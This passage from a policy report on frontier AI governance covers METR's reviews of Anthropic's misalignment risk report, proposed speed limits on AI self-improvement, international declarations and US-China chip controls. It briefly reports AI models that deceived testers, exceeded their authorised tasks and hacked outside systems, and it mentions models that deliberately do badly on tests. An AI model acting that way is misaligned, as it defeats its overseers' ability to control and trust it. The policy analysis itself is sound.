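A request to delay publication is weaker than a right to impose a delay, but it could still matter. If an evaluator found a serious fault two weeks before a launch, a one-month delay would mean customers were already using the model when they learned of it. Some delays are justified, since publishing an unfixed security flaw would help attackers. A sensible agreement would probably set a maximum delay and let the evaluator warn a regulator in the meantime.

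One objection to all these arrangements is that the companies control access. They choose the evaluators, negotiate the terms, and can presumably end a voluntary arrangement if they dislike the results. Anthropic likens METR's staff to resident bank examiners, but an American bank cannot choose its examiner. The examiner works for a public authority and can order the bank to change its practices, while METR can only publish findings and try to persuade.

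The companies can answer that their control over access has not stopped METR from criticising them, and its two reviews of Anthropic are good evidence of this. Ongoing access also removes some of the limits that the investigators of the July attack worked under. But the arrangement works only for companies that volunteer. Embedded evaluators most need legal protection at companies that would never invite them, which is why Amodei wants legislation to require such evaluators everywhere.

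### METR's two reviews of Anthropic

METR published the first of these reviews, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on October 20. Anthropic had claimed in the risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR agreed, as a best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to the training meant to align the models. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

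Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version. After seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers cannot judge the examples for themselves, but they know that the hidden evidence made Anthropic look worse. If Anthropic had written the report alone, the redactions would have hidden that too.

The second review appeared on November 5. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had reached its own threshold for AI-accelerated research.

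Anthropic said it redacted heavily because the evidence could speed up other developers. This is plausible, since an account of how AI accelerates research could also serve as instructions. But the redactions leave everyone else relying on METR's judgement about a very important number.

The two reviews are more worrying together than separately. In October METR found the risk low mostly because capability was limited, and in November it found capability growing at about double its former rate. The main reason for METR's favourable verdict will therefore weaken with each new model unless Anthropic's safeguards improve quickly.

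### A model OpenAI held back

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it deceived more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

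The decision probably cost OpenAI money, and no regulator had forced it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said the company would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says stricter requirements are slowing its releases. So Amodei's rivals have adopted some of his caution, and Duball reports that many of the developers at the White House meeting had joined the calls for pacing. Musk's clearest public commitment is his signature on the Accord, which does not limit speed.

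Still, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only weeks. On the day of the White House meeting, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Holding back a release also doesn't necessarily slow development, because a company can still use the model, or its successor, for research. Amodei worries mainly about what happens inside the companies, and outsiders can learn little about that from a launch date.

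### Five principles for a law

Amodei set out principles for federal legislation in the second essay, in November. He continued to reject a pause as both infeasible and undesirable, adding that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His five principles are

1. required risk assessments
2. testing and auditing
3. embedded evaluators
4. speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
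5. pacing the frontier of AI.

California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish some risk assessments, but the last two principles would go well beyond current American law. Preventing full recursive self-improvement means keeping people involved in the research, while pacing limits how fast models improve, whoever does the work. A company could break one rule while obeying the other. For example, a research programme run entirely by AI on a few chips might progress slowly, while a large human team with a brilliant idea might progress very fast.

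*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two further conditions from Amodei. He wants a federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can go further in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they complied with every safety rule.

A class action in San Francisco is already testing whether OpenAI is liable for the Hugging Face attack under California's computer fraud law. If the plaintiffs win, companies will have a financial reason to contain their agents whether or not Congress acts. Even so, Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that liability is vital but insufficient.

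### Measuring a speed limit

A speed limit needs something to measure, and research has no speedometer. One candidate is the share of research that AI carries out. Suppose AI takes over a share s of the work, measured by the time people used to spend on it, and does it k times as fast. If people do the rest at their old speed, and nobody can save time by doing several parts at once, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

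1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k).

| Share AI takes over | AI works 10 times as fast | AI works instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The work that people still do limits how fast research can go. As long as they do half of the work, research can go at most twice as fast, however good the AI becomes. Most of the acceleration comes when AI takes over the last few tasks. This is a reason to set a limit specifically on *full* recursive self-improvement, because a rule that kept even a tenth of the work for people would cap the speed-up at tenfold.

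In this model, Claude's 26 percent share of Anthropic's research in August could speed research up by a factor of 1.4 at most, but METR's estimate for October was a factor of about 2. The two figures measure different things, but part of the gap probably comes from AI helping with work that people still lead, which the 26 percent does not include. A legal limit on AI's share might not cover that help at all.

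Congress could instead limit results, measured as METR did. A law might bar a company's models from improving on a fixed set of tasks more than, for example, twice as fast as in a base period. This would cover acceleration from every source, including new chips and human ideas unrelated to self-improvement. But companies could game the official tasks, and the models would eventually solve them all. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, whereas the judgement needed to run a research programme is hard to score.

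Compute offers a rougher measure. Inspectors could count and cap the chips that AI agents use for research. Chips are easier to count than ideas, but an agent improving a product might run the same software in the same building as an agent improving the next model, so someone would have to read the records to tell them apart.

Whichever measure Congress chose, enforcing it would require people inside the companies with access to internal data. Amodei therefore calls embedded evaluation the key step for verifying any commitment on pace. But a speed limit would give evaluators much more responsibility than they have now. METR can currently publish an estimate with considerable uncertainty. If a company had to halt work when the figure passed 2, its lawyers would dispute whether the true value was 1.9 or 2.1.

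### Who could block a model

Before the November essay, Anthropic had been circulating a confidential bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Two provisions help explain why: evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

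Licensing would give a public authority some say over who is competent and independent enough to be an evaluator. Without it, a company could look for an evaluator with low standards. But a licence does not guarantee rigour. America's main credit-rating agencies had official recognition before 2008 and still gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities, whose sellers paid for the ratings. A licensing office might also be slow to approve new evaluators in a field with few experts. It would therefore need rules about who chooses the evaluator and who pays, and enough staff to apply them.

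The rule on blocking models makes a bigger difference because it determines who has to prove what, and when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, the side that must prove its case usually loses. A government that took METR's October review to court under Anthropic's draft would lose, since METR's best guess was that the risk was low. Under the licensing rule that Marcus favours, the developer would have to show with high assurance that its model was safe. It would probably fail on the same review, because METR found the evidence far from adequate for ruling out misalignment.

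Anthropic's approach would protect companies from officials who acted on a hunch or disliked a company for political reasons. But it would also delay action when it is most urgent, since a catastrophic risk may be hard to demonstrate until it is very close. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission can restrict a model first, and the company can then challenge the decision in court.

The leaked draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. In November Amodei opposed broad federal override of state safety rules, a position closer to what the advocates wanted. Mowshowitz agrees with him and would accept only a very narrow override, covering the specific matters a federal law already deals with.

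### The antitrust question

The leading AI companies might break the law if they agreed to slow down together. American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and an agreement to limit output is among the clearest violations. Individuals can face up to ten years in prison. A court would have reason to be suspicious of an agreement to slow down, because it could save each company billions in computing costs while customers waited longer for better models.

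The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree about. Sharing a method for testing whether a model can escape its sandbox should cause little trouble. A common safety standard is riskier if smaller rivals cannot afford to meet it. An agreement not to train a larger model before a certain date would look very much like a cartel, whatever the motive. The Accord's regular meetings on standards mostly involve the safer kinds of agreement, though lawyers will want the companies to avoid discussing release dates.

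Companies could pace their development without an agreement, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do. Antitrust law generally does not punish a company for simply watching a rival and responding. Published findings from embedded evaluators would make this easier by showing each company what the others were doing. But the arrangement is fragile because a company that saw a rival speed up could not contact it to ask why.

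Congress could grant an antitrust waiver. The objection is that a few large firms would then write the rules for the whole industry, and newer and smaller developers would have to follow them without having helped to make them. The best reply is that Congress could limit the waiver to safety, require officials to attend the meetings, publish what the companies decide, and let the waiver expire after a year or two. If Congress or an agency set the speed limit itself, the companies would need no agreement and hardly any waiver. Amodei's legislative principles point toward this approach. It would reduce the danger of rules that favor the leading companies, but some danger would remain because officials would still depend heavily on those companies for technical advice.

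### Self-interest, and whether the plan is enough

Anthropic could benefit from a slowdown because it is one of the leading companies, and a limit on everyone's pace would make it harder to overtake. Hosting six evaluators would be easy for a company with billions in revenue but not for a start-up with 30 employees. The timing also invites suspicion, since Basu reports that a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing included a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion alongside a warning to investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A reputation for caution may help Anthropic sell its shares and its product.

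Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators. He replies that the company has repeatedly given up revenue, or large parts of its commercial lead, for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts its own interests, and sometimes does not. Anthropic's motives may not matter much to a legislator. A rule that applied only to very large developers, as SB 53's main duties do, would bind Anthropic and exempt start-ups. Inviting METR in also exposed the company to criticism just as it was preparing to sell shares.

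Mowshowitz's main complaint is that the plan does too little. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which careful companies attract the best staff and customers, which pushes others to copy them. He tells new recruits to inform the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, and says those companies soon take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but calls Anthropic's "top" "woefully inadequate". He thinks Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to lead the race on safety, and that this draws its rivals into both races.

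The reply is that a leading company has more influence. Amodei admits that leading also accelerates the field, and that a company in second place can still set an example, though a less powerful one. The dispute is therefore about how much extra influence Anthropic gains from being ahead and how much faster everyone else moves because of its lead. METR has roughly estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic, but nobody has a comparable figure for Anthropic's effect on its rivals' speed or safety.

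## International declarations without binding force

The last step of Amodei's plan needs agreements between governments. So far governments have mostly issued declarations on AI, which are only soft law. Norway and Finland led one, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, on September 21, 2026. President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced another, the Paris declaration, on November 9, 2026.

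### A week at the United Nations

The Call appeared as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, two months after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) recounts the week. On Monday a UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". On Tuesday Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" of AI, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On Wednesday the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

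The companies were therefore asking for more coordination than the American president would accept. The United States can veto Security Council resolutions, so his position also ruled out binding action there for the time being.

### The Call for Control

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to write safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expert help and trusted evaluations. It also asks UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI crosses certain levels of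 capability.

The leaders who signed the declaration promised very little. No company signed, so the organisations that would have to carry out the testing have not agreed to anything, and the text does not specify who would make the tests mandatory. The request for a new institution is addressed to all 193 UN members, most of which did not sign. Only the middle request is largely within the signatories' power, and it has no deadline.

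The Call's two sponsors wanted more than its text contains. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said the most advanced models must develop at a speed that lets people keep control of them (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). The Call mentions warnings about the pace of development but does not ask anyone to slow down.

Counts of the signatories vary. The original text has 22 names but represents only 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Aguirre's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, reported 22 countries. A day after the launch, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. The Call was open to new endorsements, so another country may have joined by then.

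### The Paris declaration

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is longer, and companies signed it too. The Government of the Netherlands has published the full text.

| | Call for Control | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Companies should test before release and admit independent evaluators | Signatories will build a common evaluation framework; developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
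| Publication | Safety protocols should be transparent | Signatories will publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format and create a public repository |
| Incidents | Governments should share reports of serious incidents | Signatories commit to sharing information and will explore whether a new mechanism would help |
| Shutdown | AI must stay under human control; no mechanism named | Developers will build ways to shut down models within their control |
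| Whistleblowers | Not mentioned | Governments will offer secure, confidential channels |
| Liability | Not mentioned | Governments "recognize the need" to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage |
| International body | Explore creating one | Rely on existing networks |
| Who would check | Outside evaluators, and perhaps the future institution | National authorities and outside evaluators; nobody checks the declaration as a whole |
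| Deadline | None | None |

The shutdown promise is the most concrete, because it applies "during training and internal use" and so covers tests like the one in July. The promise would not have ended the attack on Hugging Face any sooner, since nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to shut down. It also doesn't cover copies of open-weight models that other people run. Developers "acknowledge" the risk of abliteration (editing a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests) but do not promise to do anything about it.

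Developers promise to support outside evaluation where it is appropriate, proportionate to the risk, and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could therefore keep the promise without changing its practices.

Signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. The effect of this commitment depends on which standards exist. The EU has set some through its AI Act and Code of Practice. In the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are based, the federal government relies mainly on the voluntary Accord.

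The official versions of the Paris Call differ on verification. The French version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version both list it among the areas that urgently need results. The Canadian version, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), leaves the word out. Lawyers would dispute that omission in a treaty, but it hardly matters here because no version explains who would verify what.

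### Who signed and who stayed away

The Canadian list of November 9 has six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups, including LawZero, the safety organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The Dutch list, published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine countries. It omits Sakana AI, leaving nine companies, and lists no civil society groups.

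Only five countries appear on both the Call and the Dutch list for Paris: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Fifteen countries that had signed the Call in September, including Germany, Spain and Singapore, were not on the Paris list. France, Japan and the United Kingdom were on the Paris list but had not signed the Call.

The United States and China signed neither text. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions anyway. Google and Meta also did not sign. Of the six companies that signed Trump's Accord in September, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed in Paris.

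Declarations with weaker commitments can attract both leading AI powers. In February 2025, China was among 58 countries that signed a call for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI at an earlier Paris summit, but the United States and Britain refused, according to The Brussels Times's *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). A year later in New Delhi, both China and the United States backed a declaration in favour of "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. Critics found it too generic to protect the public, according to AFP's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). The texts of autumn 2026 are more specific, and neither China nor the United States has signed them.

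### What became of earlier pledges

The Biden White House collected voluntary commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023, and nine more companies joined over the following year. The companies made eight promises, which included testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft and publishing reports on what new models could do. The commitments set no deadline and did not provide for an inspector.

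In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored all 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight promises. The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies got zero. Some of those companies may protect their weights well without disclosing it, but the public cannot tell them from careless ones, which limits the value of this kind of promise.

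The Frontier AI Safety Commitments were more precise. Sixteen companies made them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four others joined later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, defining the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that point.

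By late 2025, twelve of the 20 companies had published a framework. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded all twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best practices from all the others would have scored only 52 percent. Hardly any framework stated which capabilities would make the company pause development, although this was one of the main things the companies had promised in Seoul.

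Outsiders have also accused individual companies of breaking their commitments. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short safety document about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

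The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index looks at companies' conduct more broadly. For the December 2025 edition, since followed by one in summer 2026, outside experts graded eight developers on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−. None of the eight scored above a D on preparing for existential risks. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it may have chosen stricter indicators than a neutral body would. Three of the five low scorers had signed the Seoul commitments (xAI, Meta and Z.ai, then called Zhipu) and two had not (DeepSeek and Alibaba), so signing made no obvious difference among them.

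Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* reports that 27 governments and the EU agreed in Seoul to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards. Stanciuc notes that the later Paris declaration still contained no shared limits on risk.

### Groundwork or substitute

Supporters of soft law think it suits a technology that changes as fast as AI. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argue against a central global authority for now and prefer many overlapping forums. If one forum fails or stalls, others can continue, and governments can see which approaches work before they commit to any. Their model is the internet, which has run for decades without a central government, on technical standards from loosely connected organisations. They admit that this arrangement also left security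 holes that engineers had to repair afterwards. The analogy has a serious weakness if some AI failures cannot be repaired.

Soft law can also provide the draft for a treaty that governments are not yet willing to sign. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on what governments should tell one another about nuclear accidents that spread across borders. Despite these guidelines, the Soviet Union warned nobody when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and a Swedish power station raised the alarm two days later. Negotiators then used the guidelines as the basis of a binding treaty on early notification, which governments adopted that September. The Paris promise to agree on how to classify AI incidents could prove useful in the same way.

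Opponents of relying on soft law reply that voluntary rules let everyone claim progress. Al Ramiah and colleagues write, "Governance without enforcement is ignored." The French safety group CeSIA said the Paris declaration lacked enforcement power. Aguirre welcomed the speeches at the UN but wanted every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, hold executives criminally liable for significant harm, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market.

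A declaration can also permanently replace a treaty. Governments that could not agree on a forest treaty in 1992 adopted non-binding principles instead, and there is still no binding global agreement to protect forests. The White House commitments of 2023 were supposed to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". More than three years later, Congress has passed no such rules for frontier models.

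The Seoul commitments give each side some support. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both use safety frameworks like the ones companies first promised in Seoul, so a voluntary practice became part of hard law within about two years. But while California and New York made the paperwork binding, neither state required companies to hold back a model whose risks were too high.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

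Studies of compliance usually score only the companies that signed, and only once. This measures how well those companies behave but not whether the pledge changed their behavior, because careful companies are probably more willing to sign. A better study would score signatories and similar non-signatories before and after the pledge. Suppose signatories' scores rose from 50 to 65 percent over two years while the others' rose from 40 to 50. The signatories gained 15 points, but they would probably have gained 10 without the pledge, so its effect was about 5 points.

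It is hard to show that declarations replace laws, since nobody can observe the law that a government would otherwise have passed. Researchers could look at what officials and lobbyists say about a voluntary pledge when a binding bill comes up. The pledge is acting as a substitute if they cite it as a reason to vote against the bill, and as groundwork if legislators copy its wording into the bill. The same pledge can play different roles in different countries.

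The Paris declaration also contains a few promises that anyone can check. Readers can see whether the shared repository exists in a year's time and whether companies publish their test findings in a common format. It would be stronger evidence if a company kept a promise that cost it money, for instance by delaying a profitable model because an outside evaluator objected.

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. They wanted the red lines to build on companies' voluntary commitments and enforce them, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). Governments have not reached such an agreement, with less than a month left before the deadline.

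Britain may make the next attempt. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement while Britain leads the G20, the group of large economies. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that Britain plans to take international AI standards to the group in 2027. Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), whose areas of cooperation include AI security and international governance. The United States and China, which stayed out of the Call and the Paris declaration, both belong to the G20, so Burnham will have to win them over or settle for another text as general as the one from New Delhi.

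## Balance of power between the United States and China

A balance of power is a distribution of capability and authority in which no single actor can impose its will on the others. The United States and China host nearly all frontier AI development, so its speed depends heavily on what each country fears from the other. Neither joined the two declarations of autumn 2026, but they have negotiated with each other about AI all year.

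Strategists disagree about how the balance of power between the two countries could make AI development safer. Some want the United States to keep a large enough lead that it can slow down when necessary and still stay ahead. Others expect each country to sabotage any rival project that nears superintelligence, and think this threat will deter both from building it. A few propose a formal agreement to stay roughly level. These policies partly conflict. For instance, a lead large enough to reassure the United States gives China a reason to reject any agreement that would preserve that lead.

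### How the chip controls work

Since October 2022, companies have needed an American licence to sell advanced AI chips to China. The rule also covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so TSMC in Taiwan cannot freely supply Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Related controls cover the fast memory these chips need. The Dutch government also does not let ASML sell its most advanced chipmaking machines to China.

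The Commerce Department decides which chips are too powerful mainly by a score:

trillions of operations per second × bits in each number.

Since October 2023 the main limit has been a score of 4,800. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Nvidia designed a slower chip for Chinese customers, the H20, which scores about 2,400. The first version of the rule restricted only chips that both had high scores and exchanged data very quickly, so Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower connections. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on about 2,000 H800s.

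The US government has changed its policy on chip sales to China several times since. The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025, then allowed them that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory, if the government received 25 percent. Chinese officials, who want companies to buy Chinese chips, discouraged some purchases. In May 2026 MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) still described H200 sales as uncertain. In November CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed "fresh US curbs on AI chips" among the threats to better relations.

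### What the controls have achieved

The controls have probably limited China's computing power. The country has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more electricity for the same work.

Huawei's substitutes for Nvidia's chips are improving. According to specifications Huawei announced in 2025, its Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That gives it a score of 8,000, half that of Nvidia's H100, which launched in 2022. This is only weak evidence that Huawei can replace Nvidia, because the score does not measure how many working chips Huawei can make or how well they train a frontier model.

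The controls have done much less to hold back China's best models. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best publicly available American models by some months. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, which widens the real gap. But some Chinese companies keep their best models closed, so the open-weight models may understate what China can do.

This short lag is surprising if Chinese developers have much less computing power. The compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so a developer with a tenth as much compute would be about two years behind if compute were the only difference. Several things may help Chinese developers keep up. They have used smuggled chips and rented others abroad. They can also read published research, and American companies accuse some of them of distillation, which is training a model on a better model's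 answers.

The controls may therefore limit the number of model copies China can run more than the quality of its best model. This could become a bigger handicap as AI agents do more of the research, since every running agent needs chips. But the controls gave Huawei a protected market and the Chinese government a reason to pay for domestic factories. Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that further curbs would backfire. Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, so estimates of their effect are uncertain.

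### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that neither country could safely win such a race. They call the situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their argument runs as follows:

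1. A country that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and one that lost control of it could endanger everyone.
2. Rivals cannot afford to wait and see which of these happens.
3. They can stop the project first. They could steal its secrets, quietly corrupt a training run, attack a data centre's power or cooling through its computers, or bomb it.
4. Each government knows that its rivals have these means and a strong reason to use them.
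5. A government should therefore expect its bid for dominance to fail, and will not make one.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this already roughly describes relations between the great powers. To keep those relations stable, they recommend that governments make clear what would provoke sabotage, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough to avoid attacking by mistake. None of this requires a prior agreement on what is forbidden, whereas the Protective Actions in MIRI's draft treaty do.

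A government that thinks this way would attack when

q × s × D > C,

where q is the chance that the rival's project will succeed if left alone, s is the chance that sabotage stops it, D is the harm this would avoid, and C is the expected cost of the attack, including retaliation. With invented values of D = 100, C = 10 and s = 50 percent, it attacks once q exceeds 20 percent. If one intelligence agency puts q at 5 percent and another at 40, they will give opposite advice.

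Estimating q is very hard. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies who watch chips and data centres may miss a breakthrough in algorithms. Rendall and colleagues add that AI, unlike planes or missiles, cannot easily be counted, and that tests of its capabilities are often wrong. Progress may also be too gradual to present an obvious moment to act. For example, Claude's measured share of Anthropic's research rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, and no government is known to have treated that as a bid for dominance.

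Dispersed projects are harder to stop. A saboteur with a 90 percent chance of disabling each of ten independent sites has only a 35 percent chance of disabling them all. Losing one site might halt a training run that depends on all ten, but AI agents doing research could continue at the others. A copy of the model's weights could also survive the destruction of every site where the model had run. In the example above, if dispersal reduced s to 20 percent, the government would not attack until q exceeded 50 percent, which might be too late.

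Sabotage could also start a war. China could hardly bomb an American data centre without starting one, so governments would probably begin with secret cyberattacks. But secrecy weakens deterrence, because a government that mistakes sabotage for a software fault won't be deterred by it. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country could also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems, and both might then expect to win. Some analysts also fear that advanced AI could find missile submarines or make missile defences impenetrable. Others, including the political scientist James Fearon, think countermeasures would defeat these advances, but even a mistaken fear could make a government quicker to strike.

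Defenders of MAIM can reply that governments already sabotage each other's projects without going to war. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010. But Iran could not retaliate as China or the United States could, and it later built more centrifuges. MAIM probably works best against an openly declared crash programme at a few large sites. It offers much less protection against ordinary commercial research that slowly becomes dangerous.

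### Agreements to stay level

Two governments could remove some of the fear behind sabotage by agreeing that neither will pull far ahead. They would need something to measure.

| Agreement | What inspectors would measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Equal computing power | Each country's chips, including those it rents abroad | Better algorithms get more from the same chips |
| Equal power supply for data centres | Electricity capacity | Favours the country with more efficient chips |
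| A limit on the gap in capability | Each country's best models, including unreleased ones | Both sides gain by appearing weaker |
| Mutual vetoes | Every large training run, before it starts | Either side can refuse for commercial or military reasons |

A limit on electricity is the easiest to check, but an equal limit would not give both countries equal computing power. If Chinese chips needed twice as much electricity for the same calculation, China would get half as much computing from each gigawatt. It would presumably ask for a larger allowance, which would need revising as Huawei's chips improved. Equal computing power would require even more from Washington, which would have to cut its own capacity, let China catch up, or both. That would reverse the purpose of its export controls.

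A limit on the capability gap between the United States and China would let the country that is behind slow both countries down by slowing itself. For example, if neither country's best model may be more than three months ahead of the other's, the leader can move only as fast as the follower. The follower could also hide its best model, wait for the leader to stop, and overtake it in secret. The leader has a reason to hide its best model too. Inspectors would therefore need access to unreleased models and ways to detect models that deliberately do badly on tests.

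With mutual vetoes, the two governments don't have to measure the gap between them, because each approves or blocks what the other does. MIRI's draft treaty works this way for large training runs. In *Part III* of a series on secure AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider building shared control into the hardware. Each chip could carry two security processors, one from each bloc, and lock if their outputs disagreed. Neither country would have to trust the other's processor, though both would still have to trust the case around the processors. A hidden flaw in the part that issues operating licences could also let one country restrict the other's chips.

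The effect of a veto depends on what happens when the two sides cannot agree. If the default is to stop, one hostile government can shut down the other's industry. If the default is to continue under the old rules, a government that likes those rules can block every improvement. Aarne and Petrie propose falling back on a baseline set of rules, which states would have to negotiate carefully at the outset.

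Parity between the United States and China can reduce each country's fear of being dominated by the other, which may make both governments more willing to limit how fast they develop AI. Parity does not make AI safe by itself, though. Two countries that stayed exactly level could still race, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a close rival takes fewer precautions.

### What the two governments have agreed

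So far Washington and Beijing have agreed mainly to talk. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, points out that the two governments held no official dialogue on AI for more than two years after May 2024. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. MLex reported that they also agreed to establish shared guardrails for advanced models.

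The United States and China took their main concrete step during Xi's state visit to Washington in September. *Urgent* (2026), an announcement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, and sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some analysts valued the working groups it created.

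The two governments used different names for the technology. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council used "AI" for both. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". The difference may not matter in practice, since Trump uses that term for AI in general. But neither statement defines an incident, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public account of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

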